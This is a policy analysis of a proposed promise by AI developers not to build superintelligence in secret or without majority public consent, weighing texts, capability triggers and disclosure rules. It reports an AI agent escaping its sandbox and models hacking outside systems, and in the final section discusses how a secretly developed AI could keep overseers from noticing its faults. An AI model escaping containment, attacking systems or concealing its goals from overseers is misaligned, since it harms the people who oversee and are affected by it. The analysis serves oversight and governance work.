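# Promises not to build superintelligence in secret or without majority public consent: design and enforceability

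## The proposed promise and the texts behind it

A company or state project that trains the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models (the developer) could make the public this promise: "We will not build superintelligence covertly. We will not build superintelligence until a majority of the public has agreed." Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The first sentence of the promise is the secrecy clause, and the second is the consent clause.

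A developer could keep either clause while breaking the other. A company that announces it is training a superintelligence and publishes its progress every week, but never asks the public's permission, keeps the secrecy clause and breaks the consent clause. If a national referendum approves superintelligence in general terms and a company then builds one in a data centre that nobody outside the firm knows about, the public has agreed but the company has still broken the secrecy clause. The consent clause depends on the secrecy clause more than the reverse. People cannot agree to a project they have never heard of, so a consent clause on its own would rely on the developer to volunteer that it was time to ask. A secrecy clause on its own would be useful even without a vote, because legislators, rival companies and newspapers would have a chance to object before the system existed.

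Neither clause rules out superintelligence permanently, and neither mentions safety. If a majority agreed to a system that most experts thought nobody could control, a developer could build it without breaking the promise. The promise differs in this respect from most of what campaigners and companies have written, which nearly always makes safety the main condition and puts public agreement second or leaves it out.

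### What the word means

Cognitive tasks are tasks that people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, diagnosing an illness, writing software or persuading an opponent in a negotiation. "All humans" is a demanding standard because it includes the best specialist in each field as well as the average person. A chess program that beats every human is not a superintelligence, because it can do nothing else. The definition concerns performance only, so a superintelligence need not be conscious, have a body or resemble a person in any other way. Superintelligence differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term that many writers use for a system about as capable as people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

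Campaigners and officials use "superintelligence" in other senses, and the differences can affect whether a promise applies. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a release from the think tank Future of Life Institute, sets the threshold at "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". "Most" is easier to satisfy than "essentially all". A system that outdid every living mathematician, lawyer and programmer but was poor at judging what other people feel might meet the release's definition but not the stricter one.

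The US federal government now uses the term differently. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the official term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also called on Congress to write the new term into law. In American official usage, the term therefore covers ordinary AI, such as spam filters, as well as machines that outthink all humans. A federal document from late 2026 with "Super Intelligence" in its title probably concerns AI in general.

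### Why the question is practical in late 2026

The promise matters because developers are trying to build superintelligence and may not be decades away from it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman "look ahead to superintelligence" and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the rival developer Anthropic, discussed scaling laws, the pattern by which models improve as developers use more computing power. Amodei thought that if these laws held for another year or two, the likely result was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

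By September Amodei had changed his advice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and that developers now had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Their employees had expressed similar concerns in July. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 people working at the leading AI companies wrote that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, meaning that AI systems would do most of the work of designing and training their successors. The employees saw a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. John Schulman, a researcher who commented on the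 statement, said the leading developers were "very close" to AI that exceeds even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

These forecasters sell AI or are paid by companies that do, and predicting imminent superintelligence helps to raise money. Basu notes that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The forecasts may well prove too early. But the promise has to be made before anyone builds superintelligence, so even a moderate chance that the forecasters are right is a reason to settle its terms now.

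In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, attributes the sudden alarm of September 2026 to a series of incidents and new warnings from researchers. Martin also expects the companies' competing incentives to make a slowdown unlikely. That same month, Basu recounts, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A secrecy clause would not have covered those warnings, since it concerns only the building of superintelligence. But the episode does suggest that people inside a developer can know something important for months before people outside do.

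### Promises, demands and bans

Writers on superintelligence often confuse three kinds of text that work quite differently. A promise, one of the three, binds only the developer that makes it. The developer chooses the wording and can withdraw the promise unless it has bound itself by contract or a similar device. For example, ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that 16 companies promised at Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. That promise was conditional on risk and gave the public no role.

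A demand addressed to governments does not bind anyone. Its influence depends on who signs it and how many people do. Most signers, such as actors and retired admirals, give up little by signing because they have no superintelligence project to stop. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a partial exception, since a slowdown would affect their own work. But they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, and they could not commit their employers to anything.

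A statutory ban binds every developer within the legislature's reach, including those that would never have made a promise. The legislature sets the penalties, and only it can lift the ban. Its weakness is that a law passed in Washington does not by itself stop a laboratory in another country. Legislation can also stop well short of a ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a possible US law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the leading edge of the field. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely.

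The proposed promise is a promise in this strict sense. A developer could make it tomorrow without waiting for a parliament to act, which is its attraction, and could keep it even if no rival made the same promise. Most of the public texts closest to it in content are not promises in this sense.

### Texts that set conditions on building

The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in".

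The list of signers is unusually mixed. Hardin names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu and three more Nobel laureates (Beatrice Fihn, Frank Wilczek and John C. Mather), the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The right-wing American media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed, as did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. None of the signers Hardin names runs a leading AI developer. The list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence does not follow party lines, but weaker evidence of what the public wants, which is presumably why the Institute released a national poll with the Statement.

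Under the Statement, the prohibition could be lifted only if there were both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The consent clause of the proposed promise is weaker in that it has no scientific condition, but stricter in that it specifies a majority, while the Statement leaves "strong public buy-in" undefined. That phrase could mean support from well over half the population, or a general public mood that no vote need confirm. The Statement also doesn't specify who would declare that either condition had been met, or which governments should impose the prohibition.

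Russell, one of the signers, says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He says it would require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. That description fits the scientific condition well, since regulators keep new medicines off the market until the maker shows they are safe, and few people call that a ban on medicine. It fits the condition of public buy-in much less well, because regulators don't poll the public before approving a drug. Anyone who wants the public to have a say over superintelligence therefore needs an argument other than safety. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, hints at one, complaining that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK".

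OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026 is the nearest thing to a conditional promise from a leading developer. Altman and Brockman write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose control of the future because of how it was built. They think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. They add two principles, quoted in *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). The first is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

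Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI proposes perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts unseen text, as a common measure, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The company argues that the same rules should apply to all developers so that cautious ones do not fall behind. It cites its own decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

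Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman give no figure for the first limit, name nobody to check that developers respect it, and describe no consequence for a developer that does not. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, concludes that the whole proposal is a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That seems a little harsh, because a limit that moves can still bind if somebody other than the developer decides when it moves, as with speed limits and emission standards. But Downes is right about the text as it stands, because it assigns that decision to nobody. A developer could follow both principles and still decide for itself that each new set of safeguards was sufficient.

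Amodei's essay has the same gap. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. OpenAI's leaders say in effect that they would stop short of surrendering control. In both cases the condition concerns safety, and the people who want to build judge whether it holds. The consent clause instead puts the judgement outside the company.

### Texts about oversight

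Two agreements from autumn 2026 have signatures from far more developers than any text on the conditions for building superintelligence, but neither addresses whether to build it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026, the same day as Trump's order on terminology, and its title uses "super intelligence" in that order's broad sense. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Martinez (2026), in *Donald Trump Signs 'Super Intelligence' Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*, lists the signatures of Trump, Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk, whose company appears as SpaceXAI. The accord is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding".

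According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the Accord consists mainly of four layers of control. At the bottom, a company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into technical systems. An internal team with real authority checks whether this monitoring works and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Next, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards. At the top, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone below and makes sure that somebody acts on them. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

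A company could satisfy all four layers while building superintelligence as fast as possible. The layers are meant to catch models that misbehave, and the terms that Open Magazine and Basu report include no capability level that triggers a halt and no role for the public. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

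The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026, this time signed by heads of government as well as companies. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the official French publication, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. It contains three commitments: a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, responsibility and accountability for everyone in the industry, and the sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers commit to disclosing the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their models, and to mechanisms for shutting them down, "including during training and internal use". That phrase covers more than most company policies do, because a developer can train a model and use it internally for months before releasing it.

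The commitment to outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". With these two qualifications, a developer could easily find grounds to refuse an evaluator. The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on capability, and it does not use the word superintelligence. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, immediately complained that the Call lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

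Published lists of the signers differ. The Dutch government names nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a Canadian government announcement, lists six countries, ten companies and four non-profit organisations, and says the Call remains open to new signers. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call.

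| Text | What the signers or writers want or undertake | Who would have to act | Condition for building superintelligence | Sanction | Secrecy or consent clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Governments, by implication | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | None stated | Consent, without a stated majority |
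| OpenAI's statement, 30 November 2026 | Shared, evolving limits on superintelligence relative to people | OpenAI and all other leading developers | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold; people keep control | None stated | Neither |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Four layers of internal control, audit and board oversight | The six companies that signed | None | None reported | Neither |
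| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Common evaluation, disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | The governments and companies that signed | None | None stated | Neither |

### How near developers have come to the two clauses

None of the four texts contains a secrecy clause. The Paris Call's disclosure duty comes closest, but a developer could meet it by describing a model after finishing it, and the text does not specify who should receive the information. External auditors under the Accord would see much that outsiders otherwise would not, as would the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic has begun to admit with employee-like access. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei's November essay also disclosed a previously unknown training delay.

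All these arrangements give a few more people access to information, but they don't ensure that the public learns anything. The US government's practice in August 2026 is not encouraging. The leading companies agreed with the White House on a voluntary framework that lets officials review their most capable models, but according to Fortune (2026), the administration does not plan to make public the framework, its thresholds or which models it covers. A developer could comply fully with the framework without telling the public anything.

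Developers have spoken more warmly about consent, and for longer. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the limits and goals of very powerful AI systems should be set democratically, as The Decoder reported at the time. But they were discussing how such systems should behave, and they went on to justify building them despite the risks. Altman (2026) returned to the theme in April in *Our principles*. Tech2 summarises the relevant principle as saying that a few organisations should not make the decisions about AI development alone, and that governance must reflect broader participation. In August he told a podcaster that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The November statement goes furthest, because in it he and Brockman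 say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

Participation is weaker than consent. A company can let people participate by running consultations, publishing drafts and listening to critics, and still go ahead when most of them object. Even the November wording concerns how far superintelligence should surpass people, which seems to imply that somebody will build it, whereas a consent clause would let the public refuse to have it built at all.

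As of 5 December 2026, no developer appears to have signed a text that promises both not to build superintelligence in secret and not to build it without public consent. OpenAI's leaders have written the most that such a promise could draw on. They have stated a willingness never to build superintelligence and have described a role for society. To make the proposed promise, they would have to make public agreement a condition of their own company's project and commit to not starting it in secret.

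## What counts as building superintelligence

A developer that has promised not to build superintelligence needs to know when the promise starts to bind. Defining superintelligence as a system that outperforms all humans does not settle this, because nobody can check whether a system meets that definition until the developer has built it.

People would also argue endlessly over the comparison. There is no agreed list of cognitive tasks, or any agreed way to measure performance on many of them, such as negotiating a treaty or running a company for ten years. A developer that wanted to continue could always find some task at which some person was still better than its system.

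The promise therefore needs a trigger, a measurable event that comes before superintelligence and puts the promise into effect. The four main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, the model's skill at predicting text, its scores on capability tests, and the share of AI research that AI does. All four are proxies, and a proxy is useful here only if it gives early warning and developers cannot easily get round it.

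### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Before a training run starts, a developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and the length of the run. An outsider who knows how many chips a data centre holds and how long they ran can make a rough estimate.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the most precise thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote it, work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Their draft agreement between states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP,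 and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, so they set a low limit. Their agreement would ban training new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), both 2025 models that anyone can download. To prevent secret training, it would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would need a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

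Compute is an unreliable measure of a model's capability because developers keep getting more out of the same amount. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small AI company, describes a training run that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly half a million dollars. The run used around half the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so it fell well below the level that the draft agreement would ban. A run ten times larger, only just above that level, beat every open base model at predicting text.

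Training has become more efficient through better data as well as better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, while better models and training methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the ratio may differ at the scale of the leading developers. But if it is roughly right, limits on algorithm research alone would leave most of the efficiency gain unrestricted.

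Scher and colleagues respond to this problem by restricting research as well as training. A company making a promise on its own could instead lower its compute threshold as its methods improve. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains how to calculate the improvement. The company works out how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match its new model's performance, then divides that figure by the compute it actually used. In Davidson's invented example, the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP and the new model took 3 × 10^25, a gain of about three times. The company would then divide its threshold by three. Outsiders would have to trust the company's arithmetic, which makes compute somewhat less attractive as a trigger.

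### Perplexity

Perplexity is the measure on which OpenAI wants to base its evolving limits, and the company calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ", as Constantin reports. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, a developer gives the model text it has never seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The formula is:

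perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) )

Here N is the number of tokens the model had to predict, and p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the correct ones. The part inside the outer brackets is the average loss per token, so perplexity is its exponential.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 1/8 after "I", "like" 1/2 after "I really", and "chocolate" 1/4 after "I really like", the three losses are 2.08, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of 1.39 is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

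In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards and published the scores of OpenAI's own models. He gives the scores as log-perplexity, which is the average loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68. From GPT-3.5 to that range, perplexity falls from about 2.7 to about 2.0.

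METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading models, found that the decline in these scores sped up sharply. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A developer would need almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the later one.

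The bend may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. gw does not claim to know this, but prefers it unless someone offers a better explanation. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers found no such bend in two indices of model capability. The researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

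A larger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also publishes the loss curve of Anthropic's models, points out that loss does not depend on this second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also have similar perplexity. A perplexity trigger would have registered little of the models' enormous improvement over those years. A limit on perplexity would also give developers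 a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which, as Lorica reports from Anthropic's reply, brings its own difficulties in getting models to behave as intended.

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement, because the test text comes from the company's private code. Private code is a good choice because a model may have memorised public text, whereas OpenAI's staff know that their code "is not out there", as one of them says in remarks transcribed in *GPT 4.5*. But each developer has different private code and cuts text into tokens differently, which changes the average per token, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.76 at Anthropic. Developers could fix this by scoring every model on the same secret text and averaging over characters instead of tokens.

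Even then, nobody would know in advance what a given score meant. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, complaining that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. A developer can use perplexity to predict that a model will be better than the last one, but not that it will be a superintelligence.

### Capability tests

Tests come closer to the definition because they measure what a system can do. An examiner gives the system a fixed set of tasks and counts the successes. Anyone with access to the system can do this, including a rival or a government institute, so tests depend less on the developer's word than perplexity does.

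However, models are now scoring at or near the top of the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software. Once a model reaches the top of a test, the test can't distinguish it from a much better one. This is especially a problem for skills that help develop better AI. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that these skills are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

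Scores also depend on how the test is set up. GPT-6 Astra earned its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness, the software that connects a model to a task, designed by OpenAI. With the test's default harness it scored 62.7%, according to the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI's harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. If a promise had set its trigger at 80% on this test, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed it only with OpenAI's harness. A test-based trigger therefore has to specify the setup or, better, count the best score anyone obtains.

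The other weakness is timing. An examiner can test a half-trained model, but not one that exists only as a plan.

### The share of AI research done by AI

The fourth candidate trigger is the point at which AI research is largely automated. Each generation of models could then speed up the development of the next, a process that many people expect to lead to superintelligence. A promise with this trigger would take effect before that process had run very far.

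OpenAI has published the most detailed figures. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In a follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (November 2026), it estimated that, of the research tasks agents were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help.

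Success rates vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching over training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The result also depends on what one counts. In September, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) objects that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. The objection is right, and a developer could easily choose whichever measure suited it. Agents already do about three-quarters of the work at OpenAI by running time, but they complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. A promise that took effect when AI did "most" of the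 research would therefore apply under the first measure but not the second.

Only the developer has the logs that these figures come from, and it could keep the reported share low by having a person approve each step. A better version of this trigger might depend on who makes the decisions. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. If AI took over any of those jobs, employees would notice and could report it without calculating a percentage.

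This trigger has another advantage for a promise about consent, which is that OpenAI has already accepted in principle that the public should have a say at about this point. In its September report, the company concedes that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend partly on "informed democratic choices".

### Three hard cases

A simple trigger would miss some routes to superintelligence. A developer might take many small steps, combine thousands of modest models into one system, or find better algorithms without using more compute. The table shows how well each trigger detects these routes.

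| Trigger | Many small steps | Thousands of modest models | Better algorithms, same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Works if the count includes earlier versions | Fails | Fails unless the threshold falls as methods improve |
| Perplexity | Works | Fails | Works for pretraining only |
| Capability tests | Works until models reach the top score | Works if examiners test the whole system | Works |
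| Share of AI research done by AI | Works once the method of counting is fixed | Works | Works only if AI did the research |

Small steps are the easiest case to handle, since a fixed level applies however a developer reaches it. The exception is a compute threshold that applies to each training run separately. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, train it further with another 9 × 10^23, and call that a new run. Neither run exceeds 10^24, but the finished model has had 1.8 × 10^24. The count should therefore add up the training compute from every version of the model. Wording such as "a major advance on our previous system" would be worse, because a developer could keep every advance minor.

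Training compute and perplexity can miss what a system of many models can do. A thousand copies of one model, dividing up a problem and checking each other's work, may solve problems that a single copy cannot, but copying a model changes neither its training compute nor its perplexity. Perplexity also does not reflect what a single model gains by thinking for longer. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning does not lower the score. The 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft would help indirectly, because running thousands of copies takes many chips. The simplest fix for a company's promise is to write "system" instead of "model" and to test the system as a whole.

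The main reason to prefer perplexity to compute as a measure is that algorithms improve. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains drive so much of the recent acceleration. Compute limits would still reduce the gains from some new algorithms because, as Davidson explains, some help substantially only in large training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a new design improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP but 4 times at 10^25. Magic's result suggests that plenty of progress would remain possible under a compute limit.

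No trigger works in all three cases on its own, so a sensible promise would use several and become binding when a developer crosses any one of them. Capability tests and the research share seem best for judging existing systems, while compute and perplexity are more useful for judging future ones.

### When building begins

"Building" could mean planning a system, training it, using it inside the company or releasing it. A promise that covered planning would be too broad, since it would forbid developers to write down how they would make a superintelligence safe. If building meant releasing, the promise would apply too late. A developer could train a superintelligence, use it for its own research for a year and still claim to have kept its promise. METR's chart of OpenAI's scores already includes an internal model, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a further gap between that model and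 GPT-6.2, the latest released model on the chart.

Training is the natural starting point, provided that it includes reinforcement learning and any later training as well as pretraining. A developer can estimate how strong a model will be before finishing the run. Kaplan writes that developers can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and they can predict the loss from smaller runs. The promise could therefore bar a developer from starting a run that it expects to cross the threshold. It should also require the developer to stop a run that goes further than expected, because otherwise the developer could evade the promise by underestimating the model's strength.

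A promise needs to mention internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, separately from training. A model that was below every threshold when its training ended might become part of a much more capable system once the company connected thousands of copies and gave them its research to do. A promise that covered only training would not apply to this step, because it involves no training run.

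### Setting the threshold too early or too late

A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be far too low for one company's promise, though it might make sense in a treaty that bound everyone. The company could not train another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 without first winning a majority vote, and it would have to stop work on ordinary products such as coding assistants and tools for medical research. Few companies would make that promise. The public would also be voting on models like those already in use rather than on superintelligence, and a developer might later claim that a yes vote had approved superintelligence.

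A threshold can also be set too late. If the promise took effect only when AI did all AI research without human direction, the company would have to stop when it was least able to, because the systems might by then be advancing faster than its staff could follow. A promise that took effect only after proof of superintelligence would come too late to stop anyone from building it.

The MIRI draft sets a lower level for monitoring and a higher one for a ban, which suggests a way between the two. A company could likewise adopt a notice line, at which it tells the public that superintelligence may be near and asks for a decision, and a stop line, which it will not cross until a majority has agreed. The distance between them should match the progress the company expects to make while the public decides. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI put its stop line at a log-perplexity of 0.70, where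 it expects transformative abilities to begin, and that a proper public decision took a year. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, the notice line would be at about 0.86, which the model that scored 0.76 has already passed. If gw is right and progress falls back to its earlier pace, the notice line would be at about 0.72, which that model has not reached.

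## What counts as building it in secret

When a developer reaches its notice line, it has to tell the public that superintelligence may be near. But every AI company keeps secrets, and many of them are harmless or even useful. If the secrecy clause banned all secrets, a developer would have to publish its source code and its customers' conversations, and no company would make the promise. The clause therefore has to specify which facts the developer must disclose and to whom.

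A developer can hide five things about a superintelligence project: that it exists, what its models can do, how they are used internally, the methods used to build them, and the models' weights. Weights are the billions of numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The developer can hide any of these five things from its own staff, its board, the government, its rivals or the public.

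A project's existence can be public while its progress is secret. When Ilya Sutskever and his co-founders launched Safe Superintelligence in 2024, they announced that the company had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". In the Apollo Research study *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues infer that such a company would very probably keep all its earlier systems to itself. Outsiders would then know that the project existed but not how close it was to succeeding. A clause that only banned hiding the project's existence would allow this.

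According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, and that at first only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area. A developer can therefore disclose what a model can do without releasing those abilities to the public.

The table proposes what a workable clause would require.

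| | Staff | Board | Government | Rivals | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the project exists, and its aim | Tell | Tell | Tell | Tell | Tell |
| What the models can do | Tell | Tell | Tell | Summarise | Summarise |
| How the company uses them internally | Tell | Tell | Tell | Summarise | Summarise |
| Methods | Tell those who need them | Tell on request | May hide | May hide | May hide |
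| Weights | Give to those who need them | May hide | May hide | May hide | May hide |

The columns for rivals and the public are identical because anything a company tells the public also reaches its rivals. Methods and weights stay private because people do not need them to decide whether they want superintelligence. Officials and researchers need to test the models, but they can do so through an interface the company runs, without taking a copy of the weights.

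The clause should also forbid creating false impressions. A company that calls its released model "our most capable system" while running a much stronger one internally has hidden the stronger one, even if it never denied having it.

### Why a hidden project is more dangerous

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025) makes the best-known case against secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, just below superintelligence. He expects that a company with such a system would by default keep it secret for some months, known only to a few teams, the leadership and the security staff. Meanwhile, the company would use the system to automate its research and build stronger ones.

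Kokotajlo argues that this would make it easier to lose control of the AI. A few dozen people would have to work out whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. Overseers can notice and retrain a system that has the wrong goals but does not interfere with them. But some faults would lead a system to stop its overseers from noticing. A single fault of this kind could be catastrophic if the system was more capable than its overseers and had wide access to the company's computers. Kokotajlo expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few such faults.

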